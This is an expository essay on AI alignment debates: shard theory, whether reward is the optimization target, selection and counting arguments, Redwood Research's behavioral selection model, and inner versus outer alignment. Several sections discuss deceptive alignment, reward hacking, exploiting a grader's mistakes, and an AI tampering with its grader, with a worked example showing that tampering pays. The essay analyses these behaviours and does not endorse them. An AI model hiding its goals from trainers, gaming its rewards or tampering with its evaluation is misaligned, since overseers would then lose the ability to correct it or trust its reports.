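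Other readers took shards to be several mesa-objectives under a new name, but some shards clearly aren't. In Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a detailed story about training an AI to make diamonds, a stray reward strengthens the rule "if near a wall, turn around", which involves no search and no criterion. But according to the topic page on shard theory at the discussion site LessWrong, the shards of a large network can be intelligent enough to model as negotiating with one another, which makes them sound like small optimizers. One commenter on the diamond story complained that shard theory starts with simple rules and ends with near-rational negotiators. In the commenter's view, this left the old mystery of how a bag of heuristics becomes a rational agent unsolved, and only relocated it to within a single mind. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap. He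 thought that shards "aren't quite best modelled as rational agents", but he was confused about how they are and aren't like agents.

Charles Foster had a similar complaint about the other side. He pointed out that if we explain an agent's decisions by a smaller agent inside it that consults an evaluator, we still have to explain how the smaller agent decides.

Critics also called shards a passing stage on the way to a single-minded optimizer. Turner partly agreed. He wrote that goals have a "(presumably) final form of globally activated optimization of a coherent utility function", though he thought shards were the more natural form in which to specify them. But he rejected the idea that the optimizer would be single-minded. He was 80% confident that it is very hard to train an agent that ends up maximizing only the quantities people usually discuss, such as the number of diamonds or of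 happy people. He expected the final utility function to also include odd terms, such as how often the agent has to look at a cube in a blue room. One reason was that agents store useful conclusions, like "dying is bad", instead of working them out again for each plan, and these conclusions then become values in their own right.

### Are human values inner alignment failures?

Turner used the other side's phrase to describe how people relate to their reward circuitry. His evidence was that they don't try to get as much reward as they can out of it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade, for example, isn't maximizing his reward. On Turner's account, the soldier is acting on values, such as protecting his friends, that past reinforcement gave him. Turner also quoted the case of a woman whose doctors had placed an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She could operate it herself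 and spent whole days doing so. She lost interest in her husband and children, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Turner thought this was what happens when someone optimizes the circuitry fairly competently.

He admitted that things people value can become rewarding by association. After he and his girlfriend played a video game about a goose, he grew fond of geese and inferred that even thinking about them had become rewarding. Values and reward may therefore match more closely than the soldier's case suggests.

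Someone using the 2019 vocabulary could accept the phrase with some adjustment. Hubinger and colleagues thought that human brains run goal-directed optimization alongside their heuristics, so a person can count as a mesa-optimizer. The base optimizer would have to be learning within one lifetime, not evolution, and the reward circuitry would have to supply the base objective, but their definition allows this. The phrase fits Turner's views less well. He denies that reward encodes a goal, so on his view a person's values can't fail to match one. That may be why he disowned the phrase in a note.

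The same user could also agree that the failure was a good thing. If the base objective is bad, a mind that doesn't adopt it may turn out better than one that does.

They are more likely to object to what Pope concluded from this. He argued that researchers should find out which values come from inner alignment failures under different conditions, then try to arrange a failure that gives an AI human-compatible values. But inner alignment can fail in a great many ways, and we can't learn from the human case how many of them lead to values we would like, because human values would have counted as human-compatible whatever process had produced them.

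Turner guessed that the evidence was worth only about one bit against the inner/outer framing. One bit doubles the odds, so someone who had thought inner alignment and inner alignment failure equally promising ways to give an AI human values would now give inner alignment one chance in three. He said he would have moved toward the framing if he had found that people ultimately want to satisfy a circuit that faithfully represents their motives.

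### The diamond story

Turner told the story in shard theory's terms, using Hubinger's training-story format. He chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. The AI only has to end up making a lot of them, and for this exercise it doesn't matter that the AI kills everyone along the way.

Training starts with a large network that has learned to predict many kinds of data and then to imitate people moving around in simulations, sometimes towards diamonds. It therefore probably has a concept of a diamond before it gets any reward. The trainers then use a policy gradient method to reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects swapped in for them. Few of the network's existing concepts separate the rewarded approaches from the penalized ones as well as "diamond nearby" does, so Turner expected the updates to build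 a rule like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it". At this stage the network knows nothing about training, so it can't be behaving well just to protect some other value.

The tasks then get harder, with chess games and real mazes that each end at a diamond. The trainers also give the AI a negative reward for taking two diamonds for certain and a positive one for taking a 50% chance of five. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so these rewards push the AI towards caring about the expected number of diamonds. Shards for gaining power and winning games grow too, along with weaker ones for reward and human approval, but the diamond shard grows most because every reward involves a diamond. Once the AI understands its own training, it avoids updates that would make it care less about diamonds, since it predicts that they would lead to fewer diamonds.

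The story ends with what Turner called a values handshake. By then one part of the diamond shard favours acquiring diamonds almost everywhere, and another part favours looking at them when they are close. Suppose the AI has a brief chance to acquire 100 diamonds far away. Using made-up numbers in the formula, the acquiring part adds 1 point per diamond, and the looking part adds 200 points for staying to look, but only when a diamond is in view. The AI then goes for the 100 diamonds if none is in view, by 100 points to 0, but stays if one is, by 200 to 100. Fetching the 100 first and looking at the nearby diamond afterwards would satisfy both parts better. Turner supposed that an AI able to modify itself would remove such conflicts by adopting one stable utility function covering what its main shards favour.

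In December 2022 he added a note that the story isn't an attempt to get a diamond maximizer, an agent that cares only about diamonds. He thought such an agent would be extremely hard to make.

### Soares and Wentworth object

Soares had already replied in October, in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022). He thought that an AI trained only around diamonds would never learn to think, and that tasks hard enough to teach it to think would also promote goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He expected the diamond goal itself to break up into a liking for glittering things, for stones cut in certain styles, or for being *near* diamonds rather than for diamonds existing. He also complained that Turner had solved an easier problem than the original, which was to build an AI that definitely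 maximizes something simple.

Turner agreed that the AI would develop shards that had nothing to do with diamonds. He asked why the liking for glitter would form "rather than" a diamond shard and not alongside one. But he agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly, and named this as a primary way his story could fail. He hadn't claimed to solve the original problem, and thought that choosing it had been a mistake.

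John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, commented under the story that most of its pieces were basically right but that it had one fatal flaw. The people giving rewards will make some systematic mistakes about diamonds. An influence that tracks what people reward will then fit the training better than one that tracks diamonds, so training will strengthen it more. This doesn't require the AI to know that it is in training or to set out to cheat. Wentworth's example was an AI that learned from human judgments to hold a grabber in front of a ball so that it seemed to be grasping it. He also noticed that the trainers in Turner's story reward the AI for approaching diamonds and never for making them. The AI might even come to dislike the existence of diamonds far away from it.

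Pope answered that learning systems rarely work out the hidden process behind their rewards. People know about their own reward circuitry only from neuroscience, and even neuroscientists don't spend their lives trying to activate it. Wentworth replied that the AI only needs to pick up a simple pattern in the errors. Pope granted that something like this would happen, but he expected the AI to have both influences, among many others with slightly different ideas of a diamond. For example, it might prefer cut stones to rough slabs. Turner made the same point by asking what would go wrong, beyond a somewhat stronger pull towards cut gems, if the trainers rewarded 99% of approaches to cut gems and 90% of approaches to uncut ones.

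Whether an influence that fits the labelling mistakes comes to outweigh one that tracks diamonds depends on how quickly the better-fitting influence gains weight. Wentworth expected an influence's weight to grow exponentially with the number of bits it predicts correctly. Turner had imagined between 50 and 1,000 labelled approaches. If there are 1,000, and 10 are mislabelled in a consistent way, each of those 10 might double the weight of the influence that fits the mistakes relative to the one that tracks diamonds. It would then end up with $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as much weight. If weight instead grew in proportion to the number of labels fitted, the ratio would be 1,000 to 990.

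Turner guessed that the effect of errors was closer to the proportional rule. He conceded that under the exponential rule a few shards, or perhaps one, would control far more situations, and that fewer shards might be left in the final utility function. Wentworth then said that the exponential rule wasn't obvious, and that his argument didn't depend on it because several other conditions would also produce an agent that cares about what the trainers measured. He suspected that Turner mainly cared whether each decision comes from a few dominant shards or from a large ensemble, and he didn't see why that mattered.

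### Which values survive reflection?

Turner compared shards to parties negotiating an agreement, and thought that having more of them made it more likely that some would reflect our values. Wentworth doubted that having some of the right values is enough. He cited Yudkowsky's argument that removing only boredom from human values would result in a dystopia.

Soares expected the outcome to depend heavily on how the AI resolves its inner conflicts. He observed that most people probably couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one by one, yet a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might decide to care more about people who are out of sight, or less about those in front of them. The strongest feeling may not survive reflection. A person may love mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but the unease could be what remains.

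Turner saw a straightforward reason for the diamond shard to survive. An AI that decides by asking which plan leads to more diamonds won't adopt a utility function that produces none. He expected shards that compete only for materials to share them, so that one kind of comet might go to diamonds and another to staples. But a shard such as the enjoyment of mockery, which directly opposes more powerful ones, could well disappear. He still called Soares's worry "live and legit".

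His argument works only if the diamond shard is active while the AI is choosing its new utility function, because Turner's description limits the handshake to shards that are "activated at the time of the handshake". A commenter under Soares's post thought that very few would be, mostly ones closely tied to planning, such as a shard for seeking power or doing science. The AI would regard its other shards much as the commenter regarded an urge to eat ice cream, as something to plan around rather than a moral value. Another commenter suggested treating reflection as one more context, and rewarding the AI when it reflects and concludes in favour of more diamonds. In the formula, the result then depends on how large $a_i(c)$ is for the diamond shard when $c$ is the AI thinking about itself, which nobody in the exchange had a way to measure.

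One commenter, who doubted Soares, asked whether people stop having children as they grow smarter and more powerful, since evolution also gave them interests like curiosity. Another answered that people with more education and income do have fewer children. Many use contraception, spend the money on other things or keep pets instead. But birth rates below replacement are still above zero, and the first commenter pointed out that hardly anyone in rich countries gives up having children for the sake of education. This looks more like the desire for children partly surviving than like Soares's forecast. Human behaviour is only a rough guide, though, because Turner and Soares were arguing about an AI that can rewrite its own values, which people can't do.

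### Common ground on goals

Hubinger and Turner could probably both sign something like this:

A trained network may choose plans by an explicit criterion, act on many learned influences that depend on context, or do some of both. Two networks that earned the same rewards may pursue different things. If a network becomes able to examine and change itself, its influences may settle into one consistent objective, which could still have many terms.

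Hubinger accepted a description of a goal that doesn't mention search. Turner wrote a dialogue in which an AI "terminally cares" about gold coins if, in realistic situations, it reliably reaches them whenever it believes they are nearby. Hubinger called the dialogue "a pretty reasonable representation" of his view. Soares could also accept this description while expecting that no term in the final objective would be about actual diamonds.

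## What does it mean to say that training selects for something?

Christiano expected capable systems to seek reward because reward-seekers would score better, and gradient descent tends to find whatever scores better. This is a selection argument, an inference that a trained model aims at a certain property because training favours models with that property. Turner distrusts most arguments of this kind. Their strength depends largely on what "favours" means, and researchers describe training in two ways that give the word different meanings.

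### Two descriptions of one training run

On one description, training is a search. The program looks through the possible settings of the weights $\theta$ for one with a high average reward,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} \pi_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is an episode (a whole sequence of situations and actions), $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the network produces that episode, and $R(\tau)$ is the reward for it. The sum runs over every possible episode, including ones that will never happen.

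On the other description, training is a long series of small changes. In a policy gradient method, each change has the form

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} R(\tau_k)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_t}(\tau_k),$$

which is the coin robot's update rule applied to $n$ whole episodes. Only episodes that the network actually produced appear in it. On average, the change points in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, so the two descriptions agree about a single step.

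Even a long training run can fail to produce the behavior that earns the most reward. Lawrence Chan, who wrote an early summary of shard theory, mentioned a classic case. A learning program estimates how much reward each route through a maze gives, and always takes the route with the highest estimate. Its estimates all start too low. Whichever route it tries first gives more reward than it estimated, so it raises that estimate and takes the same route forever, even if another gives a hundred times as much. Someone who knows only that the program is supposed to maximize reward will predict the wrong route.

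Turner reports in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that Shah compared these two descriptions to Newtonian and quantum mechanics. Chan also liked the comparison but remembered the second theory as general relativity.

Turner and Chan took different advice from it. Chan thought that treating reward as the target was a decent first approximation, useful in most situations. Turner stressed that Shah would warn researchers who use this approximation that it fails in some cases and that they should be "sharply aware of that fact". Both readings are fair, but physicists know roughly at what speeds and sizes Newton's laws fail, and nobody in the exchange had a comparable rule for the search description.

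### Evolution as a counterexample

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner first objects that selection arguments would prove too much. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success at passing on its genes, directly and through relatives. But it produced people, who mostly don't aim at genetic fitness. So "we selected for X" doesn't imply "we got something that aims at X".

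Hubinger and colleagues had used the same fact in 2019, in their example of the childless couple, and Yudkowsky included it in his June 2022 list. They all took it as a warning that selection can produce a capable optimizer with the wrong objective. Turner used it to argue that nobody should assume an AI will pursue reward in the first place. These conclusions are compatible, so anyone who accepted the 2019 paper could also accept Turner's objection.

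Turner used evolution as a counterexample even though he thought the analogy "relatively loose and inappropriate for alignment". A single case is enough to refute a universal rule, even if it is a poor guide to other cases. The objection is therefore weak against anyone who claims only that selecting for X *often* gives you something that aims at X.

Byrnes asked Christiano why he was discussing genetic fitness when the subject was learning within a lifetime. Christiano answered that Turner had brought it up, and that it seemed a much stronger argument for Turner's position than the one about exploration. Unlike our ancestors, who had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to act on, a language model may have read a great deal about reward before it is trained with any. Turner acknowledged that starting from a pretrained language model changes what reinforcement can act on, in a way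 he had not yet tried to analyse.

### Selection for whatever accompanies reward

Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Turner pointed out that selecting for getting reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. An agent that wants reward has no advantage over one that just wants to reach the goal.

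Chan replied that this tie becomes harder to maintain as training gets broader. Redness may correlate perfectly with reward in one maze, but not across mazes, sonnets and programming problems. With more kinds of task, fewer features correlate with reward in all of them, and training should weed out agents that pursue an imperfect correlate, leaving those whose strategy works from some representation of reward itself.

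Turner had anticipated part of this. He wrote in July that with a broad curriculum, many tasks might all reinforce thoughts about reward, while each task would reinforce its own habits only narrowly. He answered that training selects just as strongly for an agent that does each of the rewarded activities. A robot with one shard for mazes and another for sonnets would earn as much reward as a reward-seeker.

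Christiano thought that even this wouldn't produce a tie. If people rate an AI's work, the AI can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating than by doing the job well. With made-up numbers, an honest worker might average 0.99 and a rating-seeker 1.00. Byrnes agreed that the rating-seeker wins if everything else is equal, but said it often isn't. Engineers commonly add regularization, a pressure towards simpler or smaller networks. If working out the ratings takes extra machinery, and the penalty for that machinery is more than 0.01, the honest worker scores higher overall.

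In the comments on his summary, Chan said he thought it "relatively uncontroversial" that selecting hard enough for doing well at X should produce agents that care about things like X. Turner disputed this. He asked what "hard enough" meant and pointed out that the same record of button presses fits endless other targets, such as human approval until next year, followed by extremely high approval in unfamiliar situations involving cheese-making. One could object that this target is more complicated than plain approval. Turner thought that objection reasonable, but said that anyone who makes it has stopped arguing from selection and started arguing about how networks learn, which is what he wanted them to do.

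His analogy was about a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows little about animals. The gunsmith reasons that wolves with sniper rifles would easily outcompete other wolves, and concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles. He is right about the advantage, but no series of mutations leads to sniper rifles, and he would need to know some biology to realize that in advance.

Turner made an exception for cases where the candidates already differ in some trait and the selector can observe the difference, since nobody then needs to know how the trait arises. But training can't measure how a model will behave outside training. Turner compared this to hiring a dogsitter. You can reject a candidate who steals from you during the interview. People who steal in front of you probably also steal when you are out, so this selects a little against thieving dogsitters, but not against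 those careful enough to steal only when you are out.

A commenter accepted this but pointed out that agents trained on Atari games still score well from new starting positions. In CoinRun, "go to the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behavior both in training and in tests on similar levels. So a trained agent will usually keep earning reward in situations like those it trained on, whatever it has learned to pursue. Turner replied "probably, yeah", but he didn't think this showed much about which of the possible targets the agent had learned.

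Byrnes had a different worry about Chan's principle. Programmers don't want reward hacking, so they will try to design training so that it never reaches the highest-scoring policy. Chan answered that they must judge the results by some second measure, and will therefore select for the two measures combined. Turner thought selection by the second measure was far too weak to count. If programmers train 12 copies and keep the one they like best, they have applied at most $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits of selection, and no gradient from their judgement flows through the network. Another participant suggested an experiment in which one model of human preferences trains the agent and another decides when to stop.

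### The glitch that nobody finds

The Atari commenter had also written that agents "definitely" behave as reward maximizers on the training data, because gradient descent selects for this. Turner noted that Christiano had recently made a similar claim, that one should expect an agent to maximize reward on the assumption that the episode it is in will be used for training. The search description suggests this too. An episode that is never used for an update can't affect selection, so selection should favour agents that act as if every episode will be used for training.

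Turner denied that this happens even in training. He pointed out that trained agents die in video games and miss expert shortcuts. He also imagined AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, playing a version with a bug that gives it a reward of a million for performing one exact sequence of 300 actions.

Suppose that AlphaStar has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the right action at each step, and that winning a game normally earns a reward of 1. The chance of triggering the bug in any one episode is

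$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^{300} = 10^{-300}.$$

In a trillion episodes, the expected number of times the bug is triggered is $10^{12} \times 10^{-300} = 10^{-288}$. A policy that triggered it every time would earn a million times as much as one that won every game. The bug therefore determines which policy gets the most reward, but it never contributes to a training update. Each action would need a probability of about 0.91 for the sequence to be expected once in a trillion episodes.

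Longer training won't necessarily lead the program to the bug, because over time it settles into strategies that have already earned reward and tries other things less. If the chance of stumbling on the bug halves after every episode, the total chance over infinitely many episodes is less than twice the chance in the first. Turner hadn't checked the mathematics but thought something like this was plausible. He also objected to reasoning about infinite training at all, since a capable agent might set its own learning rate to zero, which no convergence theorem covers.

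The argument depends on the exploit being hard to find. With the same 1 in 10 chance per action, an agent would hit a bug that takes only ten actions about a hundred times in a trillion episodes, and each update would make it much more likely to do so again. So the example refutes the claim that trained agents maximize reward, but gives no reason to think they will leave easy exploits alone. Chan claimed only that reward hacking is "quite likely" by default and "nowhere near inevitable", and that selection at least makes it a hypothesis worth considering. Turner agreed that people should consider it, but less than they had been.

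Turner also estimated a chance of around 2–5% that agents end up making decisions primarily on the basis of reward, or something very closely tied to it, and a chance of about 60% that they care about reward for its own sake at least somewhat. It would be wrong to say that he denies AIs would ever care about reward, or that Chan infers motives from selection with certainty.

Despite his complaints about thinking in terms of selection, Turner recommended using it to come up with ways training could go wrong, and then asking whether the updates could really produce each one.

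### Counting the possible models

Hubinger made his own selection argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (August 2022). He compared three models that would all perform well in training. One has the intended objective built into it. Another has learned to look up what its trainers want and do that. The third is deceptively aligned and has an unrelated long-term goal.

Hubinger asked which of these training would produce, and said the answer depends on path dependence, or how much the outcome varies with accidents during training. If path dependence is low, all runs end up in much the same place, and the general biases of the training process determine which model results. A bias toward simplicity would favor the deceptive model. It can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, because it can work out what its trainers want to see, whereas a built-in copy of the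 intended objective has to contain all of that objective's detail. A bias toward fast computation would count against the deceptive model, because it has to do this extra reasoning.

If path dependence is high, the order in which a model learns things matters. A model that comes to understand its training before its goals are right may become deceptive and stay that way, because its behaviour leaves training nothing to correct. Hubinger was worried about deception whether path dependence was high or low, but he was more confident that it would arise when path dependence was low.

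Shard theorists expect high path dependence. Chan mentioned one result that supports them: researchers fine-tuned the same language model, BERT, with different random seeds and got models that generalized differently. He also described networks that learn to add numbers as on a clock face, where the total wraps round to zero. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had found one that did this using five main frequencies. Chan looked at four more, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and found that three used four frequencies and one used three. Such variation weakens any argument that assumes every training run produces the same result. It is also a difficulty for shard theory, because Pope and Turner hope to shape an AI's values reliably by choosing its rewards, and a process that depends on random starting weights is harder to steer.

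Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, and Pope attacked this style of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were responding to the argument that far more possible goals would lead a model to scheme than to behave well sincerely, so a model that does well in training is probably scheming. They replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. A network that has learned to put one of ten labels on photographs could label 1,000 new ones in $10^{1000}$ ways, all consistent with perfect accuracy in training, and only one of them is entirely correct. If every possibility were equally likely, the network would do no better than chance. Real networks do much better, so counting possibilities is useless without some idea of how likely training is to reach each one.

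Hubinger replied that they had counted input-output functions, while his argument was about the number of ways to implement each function. Simple functions can be implemented in far more ways. To see this with the photographs, suppose there were also 1,000 photographs in the training set. A program that memorizes their labels needs a table of about $1{,}000 \times \log_2 10 \approx 3{,}322$ bits, whatever it does with new photographs. Suppose that a general rule for recognizing what is in a photograph takes 2,000 bits. Among all programs of some fixed length greater than both, about one in $2^{2000}$ begins with the rule and one in $2^{3322}$ begins with the table. Programs that generalize therefore outnumber programs that memorize by about $2^{1322}$ to one, and the absurd conclusion no longer follows.

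This is a good answer to the parody. It also makes the argument for deception depend on the claim that a deceptive model is simpler. That claim assumes that a network keeps its goal in a separate slot, where a short goal could take up less room than a long one, and Belrose and Pope had already rejected that assumption. This is the same disagreement about goals as before, and counting doesn't settle it.

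Training also may not pick evenly from the programs or weights that fit. The discussion of *Models don't get reward*, a December 2022 essay, includes the caveat that talk of selection can misleadingly suggest a uniform draw from all the random starting points that would end with very low loss. Gradient descent starts from one point and moves step by step, so even a correct count of the good endpoints may be a poor guide to which one it reaches.

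### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, offers a restatement that both sides might accept. It rests on the principle that we should expect an AI to have cognitive patterns that lead to behaviour that causes those same patterns to be selected. The patterns can depend on context, and training increases or reduces their influence depending on the consequences of the resulting behaviour. The essay presents these causes and effects as a graph, and its author describes the essay as mostly a repackaging of existing ideas.

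Turner could recognize the household robot's trash shard in this principle, since the shard leads to the button presses that strengthen it. Hubinger could recognize deceptive alignment, because the good behaviour that a hidden goal produces in training protects that goal from being changed. The principle is also consistent with the AlphaStar example, since behaviour that never occurs can't strengthen the pattern that would produce it.

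A simple formula shows how much this settles. It is an illustration, not part of Redwood's model. Let $w_i$ be the influence of motivation $i$ and $r_i$ the average reward that it earns, and suppose that influence grows exponentially with reward at some rate $\eta$. After $T$ updates, the relative influence of two motivations is

$$\frac{w_i(T)}{w_j(T)} = \frac{w_i(0)}{w_j(0)}\; e^{\eta (r_i - r_j) T}.$$

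If the two motivations earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and training doesn't change their relative influence. This is Turner's point about the red object. If one earns 0.01 more, with $\eta = 1$ and a thousand updates, its relative influence grows by a factor of $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, which is the kind of effect Christiano and Chan had in mind. The outcome therefore depends on whether the motivations do earn the same reward, and on whether influence compounds like this. Wentworth assumed that it does. Turner guessed that growth was closer to proportional, in which case the same small difference in reward would hardly matter.

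The behavioral selection model allows for several kinds of motivation. An AI that seeks reward, an AI that schemes for power later and an AI with a jumble of drives can all behave well enough in training to be selected. Which one results also depends on other tendencies of training, such as a bias toward simplicity, which the model leaves largely open. The follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasizes that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

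The follow-up also concedes that the model leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own motives. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had raised this omission when he recommended *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* to readers. He expected reflection to be among the main influences on powerful AIs. Turner and Soares had disagreed about the effect of reflection in the diamond story. Another reader asked what happens to the model if AIs keep learning after deployment, because there is then no clear line between the behaviour that training selects and the behaviour that people want to predict.

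In January 2026 Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extended the argument to reward-seeking itself. Reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that leads to rewarded behaviour without roundabout reasoning, but the same is true of other goals closely tied to being selected. Turner had said that selection for reward is equally selection for whatever accompanies it. His point gives even people who expect AIs to care about selection a reason not to treat reward as the one obvious target. The difference could matter for safety. *Fitness-Seekers* predicted that an AI with goals in this broader class, those tied to being selected, would more likely than not behave in deployment much as it had in training, and that its bad preferences would probably be more limited than a schemer's.

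"Selection" has another meaning in work on language models. Anthropic's persona selection model, from 2026, treats a chatbot as a language model simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. Here training selects among characters that the model has already learned to simulate from text, so the influences $w_i(0)$ in the formula are very unequal before the first reward. If two characters would earn the same reward, the one that was easier to simulate at the start remains more influential.

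## Which version of inner and outer alignment did Turner reject?

Turner's main argument in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* is against one way of using the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment", though the title criticizes them in general. By December 2022, researchers had given the terms at least five meanings, several of which Turner collected in an appendix. These meanings require different things of the reward function and the trained model, so his argument applies to only some of them.

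### What the terms had come to mean

In the 2019 wording, outer alignment requires the base objective to match the programmers' goal, and inner alignment requires any mesa-objective to match the base objective. A model that runs no search has no mesa-objective, so it can't be inner misaligned in this sense. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that designers might avoid the inner problem by preventing mesa-optimizers from arising.

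A year later, Hubinger (2020) used outer and inner alignment as two of his four tests for a safety proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. The outer alignment test was whether people would like a model that tried to optimize the given loss, and the inner alignment test was whether training would produce such a model.

Hubinger gave a stricter definition in a comment on the essay *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. He wrote that an objective function is outer aligned if every model that is optimal under it "in the limit of perfect optimization and unlimited data" is aligned. The reward function must therefore have no optimum that people would regret. The definition doesn't cover the model that training actually produces, which is left to inner alignment. It assumes unlimited data because a model could get a perfect score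 on a finite training set by memorizing the answers, however it behaved on other inputs.

The essay he was commenting on used yet another definition. It counted any failure to generalize from training to deployment as an outer alignment failure, provided that training itself had succeeded. Under that definition, an agent that learned to seek red things in a maze with red doors, and then ignored blue doors, has an outer alignment problem. The 2019 paper uses the same agent as its standard example of an inner alignment problem.

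Hubinger later restated the terms as parts of a training story. Outer alignment means finding a reward function for which a model that optimizes for it would be a good model to aim for. Inner alignment means finding a training rationale that results in that model. In private, he gave Turner a looser version, that the model should have the goal the reward function *describes*. For example, if the function rewards agents for getting gold coins, the model should care about gold coins for their own sake.

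Christiano described a two-step plan on AXRP in December 2021. First, the objective must capture what humans want "well enough to be getting on with", and ideally exactly. Then the system must internalize that objective, or at least do no optimization except in pursuit of it. Filan asked whether the system was meant to adopt the objective or whether the objective was meant for ranking systems. Christiano admitted to equivocating. He said the objective starts as a ranking of systems by their behaviour, and designers hope the system will adopt the same ranking or something like it.

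In his own research, Christiano treated outer alignment as a warm-up problem in which no single decision can do much harm. With stakes that low and a good enough reward function, designers can keep retraining the system as it acts and tolerate some bad behaviour. This version doesn't require the system to internalize anything. Christiano was wary of assuming that it would, because researchers could then push most of the difficulty into that assumption. He compared this to "helping yourself to some sort of magical ingredient".

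Daniel Ziegler, an alignment researcher, used two guarantees inspired by Christiano's low-stakes problem. As Turner summarized them, the designers must be able to grade every possible training situation that the AI can understand, and the AI must avoid catastrophic decisions in every possible deployment situation. The first corresponds roughly to outer alignment and the second to inner alignment, and neither refers to what the AI cares about.

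### An AI that cares about its grades

Suppose designers want an AI to make diamonds. The AI has to choose among plans, so they give it a grader, which scores each plan by how many diamonds a very intelligent person would expect it to produce. They then train the AI to look for the plans with the highest scores, and the training succeeds completely.

Turner argued that this AI doesn't care about diamonds. It chooses plans by their scores, so it will prefer a plan that produces no diamonds but convinces the person to expect a billion over a plan that would produce a million. The designers have given it a reason to look for the grader's mistakes.

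How likely it is to find one depends on how many plans it can consider. Suppose that one plan in a million fools the grader completely, and that the AI considers $n$ plans at random. The probability that at least one of them fools the grader is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n.$$

This is about 0.1% for a thousand plans and 99.995% for ten million. A capable AI would do better, because it wouldn't choose plans at random. Turner was 95% confident that graders for real-world tasks would have mistakes of this kind.

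The designers therefore need what Turner called robust grading, an evaluation procedure that stays correct even when a capable agent searches for its errors. Improving the grader as the AI improves doesn't solve this, since the grader still has to handle every plan the AI is smart enough to consider. Turner also thought it foolish to build a system whose parts work against each other, and quoted a comparison to a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

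If the AI cares about the number a physical grader outputs, it can also increase that number by altering the grader. Penalties for tampering may not prevent this. Suppose an untouched grader gives 1 point per step for 10,000 steps, or 10,000 points in all. Tampering takes ten steps, each of which loses the AI 100 points, and the altered grader then gives 2 points for each of the remaining 9,990 steps. The AI that tampers ends up with $-1{,}000 + 2 \times 9{,}990 = 18{,}980$ points.

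Turner pointed out that nobody had found a robust grader even for making diamonds, or for copying one strawberry and doing nothing else. He inferred that the difficulty lies in robust grading itself, not in the complexity of human values. These failures are reasonable evidence against robust grading, but not for his alternative. He acknowledged that they don't show whether shaping an AI's thinking through its rewards is hard or easy.

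### Can designers do without a robust grader?

An AI that cares about diamonds has no reason to fool anyone about them. On Turner's account, designers need rewards that build this care during training, even if maximizing those rewards would be unsafe. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treats don't match the trainer's goal, so they fail the 2019 test for outer alignment, but they may still produce the dog the trainer wants.

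David Udell, who helped Turner with the essay, drew a similar comparison to raising a child. Parents could try to design a childhood in which even a genius could never gain by doing something bad. But they can safely encourage some behaviour in a small child that they would hate to see an adult take to an extreme. Children can also avoid experiences that would change what they care about.

An AI that cares about diamonds must also compare plans, and its estimates can be wrong. If it considers enough plans and takes the one with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick an overestimate, for the same statistical reason as before. Turner answered this difficulty by saying that finding a highly rated plan is only a side effect of what such an agent is doing. People planning an evening may choose the plan they feel best about, but they do it to have fun, not to have that feeling. An AI that cares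 about diamonds would have a reason to correct its estimates when it suspected a mistake, whereas an AI that cares about its grades would have a reason to exploit the mistake. But the AI that cares about diamonds still has to notice the mistake, and Turner's distinction doesn't guarantee that it will. He thought the point might need its own essay.

Turner also had not shown that imperfect rewards would work. He discussed a scheme that rewards an AI whenever it makes its trainer smile. Smiles are obviously a bad objective to maximize, but he thought nobody knew what kind of AI would result from using them as reinforcement. He accepted the objection that not knowing how a plan would fail doesn't make it safe. But he argued that researchers shouldn't be debating far more complicated reward schemes when they couldn't say what this simple one would do.

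### The argument applied to each definition

The argument is strongest against Hubinger's definition in terms of optimal models. If a plan that produces no diamonds gets the highest score, an optimal model will use it, so a reward function that satisfies the definition has to be a robust grader. Turner also asked what "unlimited data" means in reinforcement learning, where an agent's choices affect what it learns from. For example, someone who likes candy and has sworn off dentists will never collect data from a dentist's office. Hubinger could accept all this and keep the definition, since a definition can be clear even if nothing satisfies it, but it would then be a poor target for research.

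Whether Turner's argument applies to the 2019 wording depends on what "base objective" means. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze, the base objective is 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that shares this objective wants to reach doors and gains nothing by fooling the program that checks whether it has. But the paper also uses "base objective" for the criterion by which training selects models, which in practice is whatever the checking program reports. An agent that shared this second objective would want a favourable report, so Turner's argument would apply to it.

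The same ambiguity separates the two versions based on training stories. Turner was warning about a model that literally optimizes for its reward function, not one with the goal that the function describes. He worked through the looser version in a dialogue with his mental model of Hubinger, and called it "actually pretty lax" and compatible with some shard theory stories.

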